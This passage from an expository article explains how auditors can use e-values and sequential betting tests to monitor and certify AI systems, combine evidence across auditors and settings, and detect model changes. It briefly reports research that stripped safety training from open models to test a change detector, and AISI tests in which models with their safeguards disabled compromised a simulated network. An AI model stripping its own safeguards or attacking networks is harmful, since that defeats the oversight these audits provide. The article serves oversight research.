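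E-detectors rule this out. Ramdas proves that with a threshold of 20, the probability of a false alarm within the first t periods is at most t/20. With monthly periods, the limit is 5% for the first month and 30% for the first six. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that this bound isn't sufficient on its own either, using a rule that picks its alarm date at random. If the date is equally likely to be any of the first 20 months, the rule meets the bound exactly, but its average time to a false alarm is only 10.5 months.

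Ramdas also allows clocks other than the calendar, such as one that counts the samples collected. If the clock counts the months that have started, the auditor in the table can check after every prompt while adding a dollar only once a month.

Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that played badly in the 2010–11 season. They set the threshold at 1,000 so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They also considered CUSUM, an older method that resets the running evidence value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. They recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts sum because, at the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

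The limit on how often false alarms occur suits routine monitoring, where an alarm leads to an investigation and monitoring then resumes. If an alarm is a public accusation, the lifetime guarantee is worth the delay. That delay grows when an auditor watches many systems. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives a threshold for this case. With ten systems, the bet that starts in month 6 must on its own reach 10 × 20 × 42 = 8,400 before the auditor can accuse a particular system. If all ten always comply, the chance of ever accusing any of them is then at most 5%.

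### Two auditors with different records

In all these schemes, the auditor uses the same record to place bets and to decide when to stop. With two auditors, the bets and the stopping decision may depend on different records. Suppose one auditor reads a system's answers as they arrive, and a second receives a summary of them every Friday. An auditor's filtration is the record of what that auditor knows at each moment. The first auditor's filtration is finer and the second's is coarser, because the first knows everything the second knows and more.

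An e-process is valid only for stopping rules that use no information outside its own filtration. Suppose the second auditor bets one dollar and, under the null hypothesis, will receive either two dollars or nothing on Friday, with equal probability. By Wednesday, the first auditor can tell how the bet will turn out. If it will lose, the first auditor ends the audit immediately, while the second auditor's balance is still one dollar. If it will win, the first auditor waits until Friday, when the balance is two dollars. The final balance is therefore one or two dollars with equal probability, so its expected value is 1.5 instead of 1.

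*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) demonstrates the problem using two published e-processes. Both test whether the results in a sequence of zeros and ones are independent, with the same probability of a one each time. The first, based on universal inference, uses the data directly and is good at detecting results that depend on the previous result. The second, a conformal test martingale, is good at detecting a change in the probability. It turns each result into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the result compares with earlier ones, then bets on these numbers. Its filtration contains only these numbers, not the original data.

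Choe and Ramdas generated random sequences with 30% ones and stopped each at the first run of five zeros. Applying that rule requires the data, which the conformal martingale's record does not include. Over 10,000 runs, the conformal martingale averaged 1.39 (± 0.017) at the stopping time, although the null hypothesis was true. The universal-inference e-process, whose record includes the data, averaged 0.25.

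Averaging the two e-processes would therefore not give a valid e-process, because the value of the second isn't an e-value at a stopping time chosen from the finer record.

### Adjust, then combine

The first step of the remedy is to take the running maximum of the coarser e-process, which is the highest value it has reached so far. This maximum isn't an e-value, so the second step is to shrink it with an adjuster, an increasing function A for which the area under A(e)/e² from 1 to infinity is at most 1. The third step is to average the result with the other e-process, using weights fixed in advance. If both auditors have coarser records than the person who decides when to stop, both e-processes need adjusting.

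Choe and Ramdas use the mixture adjuster by default. For a peak e above 1, it is

A(e) = (e − 1 − ln e) / (ln e)²,

and A(1) = 1/2. A peak of 100 gives

A(100) = (100 − 1 − 4.605) / 4.605² ≈ 4.5.

Suppose the first auditor's e-process stands at 10 and the second's has peaked at 100. Adjusting the peak reduces it to 4.5, so the combined e-value is (10 + 4.5)/2 ≈ 7.2. A peak of 20, enough for the second auditor to reject alone, shrinks to 1.8, and the peak must reach about 950 for the adjusted value to reach 20. The adjustment greatly weakens moderate evidence, but the reduction does not depend on how little data the second auditor saw.

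In return, adjustment protects the auditor from later losses, because the adjusted value depends only on the peak. It stays at 4.5 even if the second auditor's money falls to a few cents. Choe and Ramdas simulated a fault that lasted for 100 observations and then disappeared. The conformal martingale rose to around 10,000 and then gradually lost its gains, while the combined e-process rose to only around 100 but kept its gains and eventually overtook the martingale. In the experiment with five zeros, adjustment lowered the mean from 1.39 to 0.60, which is below 1.

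Choe and Ramdas also proved that part of this loss of evidence is unavoidable. Any increasing function that turns the running maximum of every e-process into a valid e-process in every finer filtration must be an adjuster. This leaves open whether some method loses less evidence for a particular test, or does so without using the running maximum.

### Why p-values escape the correction

An anytime-valid p-value remains valid in a finer filtration without adjustment. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that it ever falls to α or below is at most α. This bound covers every possible stopping time, so it still holds when an auditor uses extra information to decide when to stop. In the Friday example, the second auditor's money reaches 2 with probability 1/2 whatever the first auditor does on Wednesday, because the first auditor can avoid recording a loss but can't create a win.

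This is also why adjusters work. By Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of the running maximum is an anytime-valid p-value, so it remains valid in the finer filtration, and a calibrator then turns it back into an e-value. Every adjuster is a calibrator applied to 1/e. For example, the calibrator 0.5/√p corresponds to the adjuster 0.5 × √e, which gives 5 for a peak of 100. That is slightly more than the mixture adjuster gives, but the mixture adjuster gives more for peaks above about 235.

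Any test that depends only on whether the money has ever reached 20 is protected for the same reason. Farran's monitor bets on ranks instead of the data themselves, and its 5% limit on false alarms holds even if someone who sees the data decides when to switch it off.

### When auditors can avoid the cost

Many audits need no adjustment. If every prompt is a fresh random draw, the bet on a 10% failure rate is fair given everything either auditor knew before the draw. The auditors can read each other's results and decide together when to stop, as long as they update the evidence with each answer before anyone acts on it. The first auditor in the Friday example could exploit the bet only because the evidence was two days out of date.

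When one record is coarser, the auditors can agree to stop on a fixed date or to base the decision to stop on the coarser record alone. They have to keep to this agreement even if the finer record shows something alarming. Choe and Ramdas suggest instead replacing the finer e-process with its expected value given the coarser record, then combining the result with the other auditor's e-process. But this expected value is often hard to compute.

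Auditors who only need to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis can skip the averaging. Under the null, each of the two e-processes has at most a 1/40 chance of ever reaching 40, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. The auditors can therefore reject when either reaches 40, regardless of who decides when to stop. Under averaging with adjustment and equal weights, a coarser e-process would have to peak at about 2,400 to reach the threshold on its own. But this simpler method produces only a decision, not an e-value that the next auditor could use as a starting stake.

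## What does a combined result establish when the audits tested different things?

So far, all the auditors have tested the same null hypothesis. In practice they often divide the work, so one might test medical questions, another legal questions and a third financial questions. They may also define failure differently or test different versions of a model. They can still multiply or average their e-values, but the result is evidence against a different hypothesis, which may not be the one they care about.

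### Looking for a fault in any setting

Suppose the three audits with e-values of 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8 drew their prompts from separate pools, one medical, one legal and one financial. Each audit's null hypothesis is that the system fails on at most 5% of the prompts in that audit's own pool. The product of the e-values is still 27.6 and their mean is still 3.3.

The product and averaging rules are proved for e-values that each have an expected value of at most 1. This is guaranteed only if the system is within the limit in all three settings. The combined e-value therefore tests the global null, the hypothesis that all three null hypotheses are true. Rejecting it means concluding that at least one setting is over the limit, without identifying which ones or how many. For example, e-values of 100, 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 25 and a mean of 33.7, although two of the three auditors lost money.

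This is often enough for fault detection, because a single faulty setting can justify an investigation. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that monitors a diagnostic model on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and wants an alarm if the model goes wrong on any of them. The paper compares the product and the average with the standard Bonferroni test, which for three settings raises the threshold for each e-value from 20 to 60. Averaging is never slower than Bonferroni, because whenever one of the three e-values reaches 60, their mean is at least 20.

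The choice between the product and the average depends on how many settings are faulty. Suppose an auditor tests ten settings, and one has an e-value of 300 while the other nine have 0.5 each. The average is 30.5, but the product is 0.6. If all ten have an e-value of 2, the average is 2 and the product is 1,024. The choice also affects how soon the test stops.

### Reversing the claim

If the auditors fail to reject the global null, they haven't shown that the system is safe. To show that, they have to make "unsafe" the null hypothesis and try to reject it. In the medical setting, the null hypothesis becomes "the system fails on at least 5% of medical prompts", and the auditor bets on a lower rate, such as 2%. Each pass multiplies the auditor's money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The bet is valid because the average factor is 1 at a failure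 rate of 5% and lower at higher rates. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a null hypothesis of the same form for control systems, that an event has at least a set probability at every step.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis now means certifying an unsafe system rather than accusing a compliant one, so α limits the more dangerous error.

Suppose the three auditors obtain safety e-values of 40 for medical questions, 25 for legal questions and 3 for financial questions. The product (3,000) and the mean (about 22.7) both exceed 20. But the global null is now that the system is unsafe in every setting, so rejecting it shows only that the system is safe in at least one. The system could still have a very high failure rate on financial questions.

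More testing doesn't solve this problem. If the system is safe on medical and legal questions, those two e-values will typically grow as long as the auditors keep testing. Once each reaches 1,000, the mean is above 600 whatever the financial auditor finds.

### Certifying every setting

To certify all three settings, the auditors must reject the union null, the hypothesis that at least one setting is unsafe. The valid e-value for this is the smallest of the individual e-values. If the union null is true, some setting j is unsafe, and therefore

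𝔼[min(E₁, …, E_K)] ≤ 𝔼[E_j] ≤ 1.

The proof makes no assumption about how the audits depend on each other. In the example, the minimum is 3, far below the threshold of 20, so the auditors can't certify the system for all three uses. The e-value of 3 doesn't show that the financial setting is dangerous, because an auditor who bet on a 2% failure rate would get about the same value after testing only 36 prompts and seeing no failures.

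Ramdas and Wang give a betting interpretation that fits this rule. When a null hypothesis allows several possibilities, the bettor plays a separate game against each and counts only the lowest balance as evidence. The rule also works while testing is in progress. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) notes that if there is an e-process against each distribution in a null hypothesis, their minimum is an e-process for the whole hypothesis. The auditors can therefore check the minimum after every prompt and run more prompts in whichever setting has the lowest value so far.

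They also don't have to raise the threshold when they add settings. They wrongly certify a system only if an unsafe setting's own e-value reaches 20, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many settings there are. But adding settings lowers power, the chance of certifying a safe system. If ten independent audits of safe settings each have a 90% chance of reaching 20, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

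A rule that uses only the three e-values cannot give extra credit for the 40 and the 25, so it cannot validly return more than 3. Suppose a rule turned e-values of 40, 25 and 3 into 6. Consider a system so safe on medical and legal questions that those e-values are always 40 and 25, but unsafe on financial questions, where the e-value is 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The union null is true, yet the rule returns 6 at least a third of the time, so its expected value is at least 2, while a valid e-value's can be at most 1 under the null. The same argument rules out any output above 3. An auditor with the underlying data may be able to do better, and the paper on e-spacings warns that taking a minimum can have less power than using e-values designed for the whole null hypothesis from the start.

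Statisticians call the claims between "at least one setting is safe" and "all settings are safe" partial conjunctions. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) describes the version for p-values, in which the claim that all the null hypotheses are false requires the largest p-value to be below α. For e-values, *Catch me if you can* (2023) and *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (2025) both give a rule that lets an auditor test whether at least r of n settings are safe by averaging the n − r + 1 smallest e-values. If fewer than r settings are safe, at least n − r + 1 are unsafe, and the average of the smallest e-values can't exceed the average over those unsafe settings.

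For the claim "at least two of the three settings are safe", averaging the two smallest e-values gives (25 + 3)/2 = 14, which is not enough. If the audits are independent, the auditors can multiply these two e-values instead, which gives 75. They could then say that the system is safe in at least two settings, though this test alone doesn't show which ones.

### When auditors define harm differently

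Suppose two auditors draw prompts separately from the same pool, and both test whether the failure rate is above 5%. One counts only complete instructions for causing harm as failures, while the other also counts partial instructions.

Every failure under the narrow definition is also a failure under the broad one. If the broad failure rate is at most 5%, the narrow rate is too, so the global null is the same as the broad auditor's null hypothesis. The auditors can multiply their e-values, and a rejection means the system gives at least partial instructions on more than 5% of prompts.

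For certification the relationship is reversed. If the system gives complete instructions on at least 5% of prompts, its broad failure rate is also at least 5%, so both auditors' safety e-values are valid against that hypothesis. Their product can be used to certify that complete instructions are rare, but not that partial instructions are, because the narrow auditor didn't count those. Only the broad auditor's e-value can support a claim about partial instructions.

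If neither definition of harm covers the other, as with privacy leaks and dangerous medical advice, the auditors should treat the two harms like two separate settings.

### Claims about average risk

A regulator may care about the failure rate across all uses, not in each one. Suppose 50% of the system's questions are medical, 30% legal and 20% financial, and the failure rates are 2%, 2% and 12%. The overall rate is

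0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%,

which is within a 5% limit even though the financial setting is far outside it.

Averaging the e-values doesn't test whether the overall rate is below 5%, because the mean of the e-values is not evidence about the mean of the risks. Using the smallest e-value is valid, since an overall rate of at least 5% requires at least one setting with a rate that high. But it is too strict, because it requires evidence that the rate is below 5% in every setting.

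The simplest solution is to draw prompts in the same proportions as real use. Each prompt comes from the medical pool with probability 50%, the legal pool with probability 30% and the financial pool with probability 20%. The chance of failure on each draw then equals the overall failure rate, so a single auditor can test that rate with an ordinary bet.

If the auditors have to sample each pool separately, they can bet in rounds. In each round they draw one prompt from every pool and add up the weights of the settings in which the system fails. With S as this sum, the betting factor is

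1 + 0.63 × (0.05 − S).

A round with no failures multiplies the money by a factor of about 1.03. If only the financial prompt fails, S is 0.2 and the factor is about 0.91. If all three prompts fail, the factor is about 0.40. The expected value of S is the overall failure rate, so if that rate is at least 5%, the factor is at most 1 on average. Election auditors have a similar task when they sample ballots separately in different counties.

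A certificate for average risk depends on the weight given to each type of question. If financial questions grew to 40% of use and the failure rate for each type stayed the same, the overall failure rate would rise to 6%.

### Finding the setting that failed

After rejecting the global null, an auditor will want to know where the fault is. Flagging every setting whose own e-value has reached 20 is risky because the chances of a false alarm add up across settings, as they do across months.

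Closed testing keeps the chance of any false accusation at or below 5%. An auditor may accuse a setting only after rejecting the global null for every group of settings that contains it. When the dependence between e-values is unknown, Vovk and Wang's method adjusts each setting's e-value to the smallest mean over all groups that include it, and the auditor accuses the setting if the adjusted value is at least 20. Suppose three settings have fault e-values of 90, 4 and 0.5. The first setting's adjusted value is the mean of all three, 31.5, so the auditor can accuse it. The second setting's is (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25, so the auditor cannot.

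For independent or sequential e-values, closed testing uses products instead of means, so only e-values below 1 can reduce an e-value above 1. In the opening example, all three e-values are above 1, so they stay at 3.1, 5.0 and 1.8. The auditors can therefore use the product, 27.6, to say that the system is over the limit somewhere, but they can't say where.

The same method can identify safe settings. With independent safety e-values of 40, 25 and 3, the auditors can certify both the medical and legal settings, with at most a 5% chance that either certificate is wrong. If the dependence between the e-values is unknown, they can certify only the medical setting, because the legal setting's adjusted e-value is 14.

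The e-BH procedure, an e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method, gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged settings that are false positives, under any dependence among the e-values. With K settings, it finds the largest k such that at least k e-values reach K/(αk), then flags the k settings with the largest e-values.

Suppose four of ten settings have e-values of 120, 70, 68 and 60, and the other six have e-values of 0.5. For k = 4 the threshold is 10/(0.05 × 4) = 50, so e-BH flags the first four. Closed testing with means flags none of them, because even the largest e-value falls to 17.6 when averaged with the six small ones, below the required 1/0.05 = 20. e-BH suits an auditor who is choosing settings to investigate further and can accept a few wrong leads. Closed testing is better for public accusations and safety certificates.

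| Question | Null hypothesis | Valid rule | Meaning of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system over the limit anywhere? | It is within the limit in every setting (global null) | Mean, or product if independent or sequential | At least one setting is over the limit |
| Is it safe anywhere? | It is unsafe in every setting (global null) | Mean, or product if independent or sequential | At least one setting is safe |
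| Is it safe in at least r of n settings? | It is safe in fewer than r | Mean of the n − r + 1 smallest e-values | At least r settings are safe |
| Is it safe everywhere? | It is unsafe in at least one setting (union null) | Minimum | Every setting is safe |
| Is its overall failure rate below the limit? | The weighted average rate is at or above the limit | Bet on prompts drawn or weighted by use | The overall rate is below the limit |
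| Which settings are over the limit? | One null hypothesis per setting | Closed testing or e-BH | The named settings are over the limit |
| Is the new version safe? | The new version is unsafe | New e-value from tests of that version | The new version is safe |

### When the model changes

A model update changes the null hypothesis, because a claim about one version's failure rate doesn't cover the next version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example in December 2026, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*,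 gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI did not use e-values, but its results show what would go wrong if an auditor carried evidence from one model to another. Suppose an auditor wants to refute the claim that OpenAI's model compromises the network in at least half of runs, and bets on a success rate of 10%. Each failed attack multiplies the auditor's money by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so six failed attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol would turn $1 into about $34, enough to reject the claim. An auditor who treated GPT-6 Astra as the same system would start with that $34 and certify the new model before its first run.

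A new dollar can be bet against the opposite null hypothesis, that GPT-6 Astra succeeds in at most half of runs. Betting on a 90% success rate gives an e-value of 1.8¹¹ ≈ 640. The count includes only completed runs, but if two unfinished runs counted as failed attacks, the e-value would still be about 26. The same bet on GPT-6.2 Astra gives 1.8¹² ≈ 1,160. The product of the two e-values is over 700,000, but it shows only that at least one of the models succeeds in more than half of runs. The e-value for the claim that both do is the smaller of the two, 640.

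A "version" also includes more than the model's weights. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled and that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Constantin adds that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An e-value from these runs is therefore evidence about the models in that configuration, not about the product the public uses.

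Evidence on an old version can still count if the null hypothesis covers both versions. In the monthly monitoring example, the combined e-value reached 24.7 in the third month. If the provider replaced the model at the end of the second month, the auditor can still reject the claim that every version stayed within the limit. But the auditor can't conclude that the new version exceeded it, because that version's own e-value is only 16.7.

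Old evidence also counts in full if the update didn't affect anything the audit measured. For example, a provider might change the billing system but keep the same weights, instructions, safeguards and sampling settings. The auditor needs to verify this, because an update that the provider calls minor may still change the model's behaviour.

After a substantial update, the auditor has to start again with one dollar but can still use old results to choose the bet on the new version, just as a second auditor can learn from the first.

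Finally, an auditor can measure how much the new version differs from the old one. Suppose the old version fails on fewer than 3% of prompts, and the two versions give different answers on fewer than 2%. The new version then fails on fewer than 5%, because on any prompt the old version passed, the new one can fail only if it answers differently. Both claims have to hold, so the e-value for the new version's safety is the minimum of the e-values for the two claims. The auditor has to run both versions on fresh prompts, but only has to compare the answers rather than grade them. This could save a lot of expert time on multiple-choice questions, but it helps little with long answers, whose wording may differ on almost every prompt.

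## What have experiments on AI systems shown?

Researchers have used e-values to check classifiers for unfair treatment, detect changes in language models, search for weaknesses and rank models against each other. They could often draw a conclusion after tens or hundreds of observations. But in every experiment a single team ran the whole audit, and no published study appears to have combined audits by different institutions. The results therefore show how the combination rules perform across data streams, subgroups and repeated runs, but provide little evidence about how they perform when auditors differ in their prompts, graders and access to the system.

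### Betting on a difference

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a model treats two groups equally on average. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans. In each round the auditor draws one applicant from each group and records a number Z. It is 1 if the model approves only the applicant from group A, −1 if it approves only the applicant from group B, and 0 if it treats them alike. The betting factor is

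1 + λZ,

where the auditor chooses λ before the round. If the two groups have the same approval rate, Z averages zero, so the factor averages 1 whatever λ is. A positive λ is a bet that the model favours group A, and a negative λ is a bet that it favours group B.

If the model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a bet with λ = 0.2 makes the money grow by about 2% per pair. The money then typically reaches 20 after about 150 pairs.

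Chugg and colleagues choose λ with Online Newton Step, an algorithm that starts at λ = 0 and adjusts it after each round, keeping it between −1/2 and 1/2. The money then grows exponentially whenever there is a gap between the groups. The expected time to detect the gap is roughly proportional to one over its square, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long.

Researchers tested the method on credit-default, US census and insurance data. It still worked when they retrained the model partway through the audit, and when they sampled people in proportions very different from the population's.

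They also offer a way to use leftover evidence when the budget runs out. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the balance is at least U/α. With α = 5% and a balance of 5, the chance of rejection is 25%. The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%, but the auditor can do this only once and can't collect more data afterwards. A company could also reasonably object to a rejection that depended on a random draw.

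The null hypothesis of exact equality is a bigger practical problem, because with enough data the test will reject it even when the gap is too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues therefore also cover the null hypothesis that the gap is no larger than a set size. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) likewise tests the null hypothesis that unfairness stays within a regulator's tolerance. If the provider reveals the model's confidence scores, the auditor can use them along with the model's decisions.

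### Has the model changed?

The same kind of bet can compare two versions of one model. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, consider a regulator who has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only through its public interface. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. If b is the score for the certified version and b′ the score for the current one, the betting factor is

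(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the versions, and ε is the tolerated amount of change. Richter and colleagues measure change by the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If this difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bet is valid.

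Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral by training them further, and saved ten altered versions of each. They then ran a test for detecting such changes on these versions. With no tolerance for change and up to 2,000 samples per test, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples for versions that had changed more, and hundreds of prompts were often enough.

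To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but with only 24 repetitions per model, that means at most one false alarm each. The proof therefore supports the 5% limit much more strongly than the experiment does.

The tolerance ε also needs to be explained to a regulator, because it is a distance between score distributions, measured by a neural network, rather than a number of extra toxic answers per thousand.

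### Auditing many data streams

Bharti and colleagues apply the bet 1 + λZ to k streams of data at once, with a separate bettor for each stream. Z can now take any value between −1 and 1, and it averages zero if the system works as intended on that stream. The global null is that Z averages zero on every stream.

They compare four ways to combine the k balances. The Bonferroni test uses only the largest balance, another test uses the product, a third uses the average, and what they call the balanced test uses half the average plus half the product. For each rule, the table gives the dominant term, without constants, of the upper bound on the expected wait when k is large and α is very small.

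| Test | Rejects when | Wait with one faulty stream | Wait with all streams faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | the largest balance reaches k/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Product | the product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Average | the average reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | half of each adds up to 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

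With k = 250 streams, ln k is about 5.5 and k ln k is about 1,380, so the product of the e-values can be a very poor choice when only one stream is faulty and the bettors' small losses on the other 249 multiply.

The balanced test avoids this with little delay. If either the average or the product reaches 2/α, half of it is already 1/α and the test rejects. At worst, the auditor has to wait for the evidence to double once more than under the better of the two rules, and doesn't need to know beforehand which rule that is.

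The last column gives only the part of the bound that shrinks as 1/k. If every stream is off by the same amount d, the full bound also contains the term (1/d²) ln(1/d²), which doesn't shrink as k grows, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the product rejects almost at once even with many faulty streams. This term comes from the time the bettors need to learn which way to bet. For d = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it is about 460 before constants, while the term in the table contributes about 2 with 250 streams. Both are parts of an upper bound, and the actual tests were much faster.

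Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams 1,000 times, with α = 0.01, which gives a threshold of 100. All streams had a variance of 0.2. The healthy streams had a mean of zero, and the faulty ones had a mean with an absolute value of 0.1.

With few faulty streams, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, and the balanced test was almost as fast. The product still hadn't rejected after 1,000 rounds. The paper gives the share of faulty streams as 5% (about a dozen streams) in the set-up but 1% (two or three) in the results, and its appendix doesn't settle which is correct. The ranking of the tests fits the theory either way, but the waiting times can't be reliably tied to a particular share.

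With 30% of streams faulty, all four tests took about equally long, and their typical balances crossed the threshold after roughly 140 to 200 rounds. The product first fell towards zero and then rose sharply after about 160 rounds, so an auditor who checked it after 100 rounds would have seen almost no evidence of a fault that was present from the start. With 75% faulty, the product and the balanced test typically crossed the threshold within 50 rounds, well before the other two.

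They then audited ConceptCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, on ten groups of images such as brain CT scans, chest X-rays and mammograms. Here Z is the model's predicted probability of disease minus the true label, which is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. The average of Z was at least 0.05 in absolute value in eight of the ten groups, and it reached 0.31 for brain CT and −0.30 for CT scans of Covid patients. Because so many groups were faulty, the product and the balanced test rejected first.

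Next, they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, where the average stayed at about −0.09. Bonferroni and averaging rejected fastest, with the balanced test close behind. The product also rejected, but later, since nine healthy groups lowered it much less than almost 250 had.

This audit measures bias, not accuracy. The average of Z in the lung pathology group was 0.000, but a model can get that average by overestimating risk for healthy patients as much as it underestimates risk for sick ones. For example, a model that predicted a 50% risk for every image would pass in any group where half the patients were sick.

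Multiplying the e-values requires them to be independent, which is plausible for ten separate image collections but would be doubtful in a hospital where the same patient's X-ray and CT scan arrive together. Such a hospital should use the average alone, even though the balanced test did best overall.

### Audits that choose their tests as they go

In all these experiments the auditor decides beforehand what to sample. But people who look for weaknesses in AI systems usually try something, see where the system performs poorly, and then test more cases like those. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such an audit can establish, given that it often covers only 10 to 50 cases.

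It can't measure average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases on purpose. Zhou and colleagues instead define a failure mode as a subgroup of cases that makes up at least a set share of all cases and on which the system's accuracy is below a target q. In their experiments the minimum share is 5%. They then test two null hypotheses at the same time:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Every subgroup above the minimum size meets the target. An auditor who rejects this has shown that the system has a weak spot.
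- The auditor's null is that this auditor's strategy will find one. More exactly, by the time the auditor has examined m cases, the strategy will have settled on subgroups below the target. If the auditor rejects this, the system has passed this particular audit.

The number m is the auditor's budget for searching. The audit can continue after it.

The test of the model's null hypothesis is a likelihood ratio like the one in the audits above. Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the system is right only 60% of the time in the chosen subgroup. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the bet is correct, the money typically reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 16 cases.

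Before each case, the auditor may use all earlier results to choose any subgroup. This would invalidate the test if the null hypothesis were about the system's overall failure rate, as with the auditor who tests only medical questions. But under the model's null, the system meets the target in every subgroup, so the bet is fair or unfavourable whichever one the auditor chooses. It also doesn't matter who chooses. Although Zhou and colleagues didn't try this, a second institution could take over the search and continue from the first one's e-value, provided both used the same target, minimum size and scoring.

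A fixed bet on 60% accuracy loses money if the subgroup's true accuracy is above about 74%, even though any accuracy below 85% counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test versions that estimate the failure rate as results come in. Other versions spread the starting dollar over many starting dates, because the auditor may need time to find the weak spot, and one version does both.

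#### Why a pass has to wait

Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget is spent, no test that keeps its false-pass rate below 5% can pass any system more than 5% of the time. An auditor therefore can't reliably pass a good system early, after 20 excellent answers, say. The reason is that one auditor's strategy might find a failure mode only at case m, while another's never finds one. Up to case m − 1, both might examine the same subgroups and get the same results. A test that often passed the system by then for the second auditor would pass it equally often for the first, for whom a pass is wrong.

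From case m on, the auditor can bet that the system is better than the target in the subgroups being examined. With a target of 85% and a bet on 95%, each right answer multiplies the money by about 1.12, and each wrong one divides it by 3, which cancels about ten right answers. Even with no wrong answers, reaching 20 takes 27 cases, so with m = 40 the earliest possible pass is at case 66.

#### What a pass is worth

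The two null hypotheses can't both be true, since a strategy can only settle on a failure mode if there is one. The auditor can therefore run both tests at the full 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting either.

If the system has a failure mode that the auditor is too weak to find, the model's null and the auditor's null are both false. The system passes, and the pass is statistically correct, but it isn't evidence that the system is sound. Strictly, it shows only that at some point after the budget was spent, the auditor was looking at a subgroup that met the target.

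Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap closes if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", which means that whenever a failure mode exists, the strategy eventually settles on subgroups below the target. As the budget grows without limit, exactly one of the two null hypotheses is then true, and a pass means that the system is robust. Some simple strategies qualify, such as sampling at random and fitting a good enough prediction model to the results. However, the guarantee applies only in the limit, and a consistent strategy may still miss an existing failure mode when m = 40. Interpreting a pass therefore requires a judgement about the auditor that the e-value doesn't provide.

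#### What happened in the experiments

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's right and wrong answers to 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The target was 85%. In three versions, the simulated system did badly in chemistry, with accuracies from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest. In a fourth, it had no failure mode. They ran each version 100 times, with m = 40 and at most 250 cases per run.

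The adaptive auditor didn't know which questions were about chemistry. It used neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system would get it wrong, retrained them after each answer, and concentrated on the questions the system seemed most likely to get wrong. Of its tests, the one that both learned the failure rate and spread its starting dates detected failure modes most often. An auditor who was told where the failure mode was could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 cases, in line with the rough calculation above. That is close to the best any auditor could do, so claims about ten-case audits deserve suspicion unless the failure is very severe.

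Two other auditors followed sampling plans fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across subjects and levels, and the other used a prediction model trained beforehand on 30 extra questions. Both had little power to find the weakness and frequently passed the faulty system. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to use such audits as certificates, because it shows that ordinary sampling plans can often produce misleading passes in practice.

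When the system had no failure mode, no method reported a failure mode in any of the 100 runs, and all methods passed the system at high rates. The better auditors needed many more cases to pass it, because they kept finding the questions on which the system was relatively weak. An early pass may therefore indicate a poor search. Changing the budget to 10 or 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

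The other main experiment used real output from a language-model pipeline that a hospital team had built to read clinical notes and extract facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing problems or substance use. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories.

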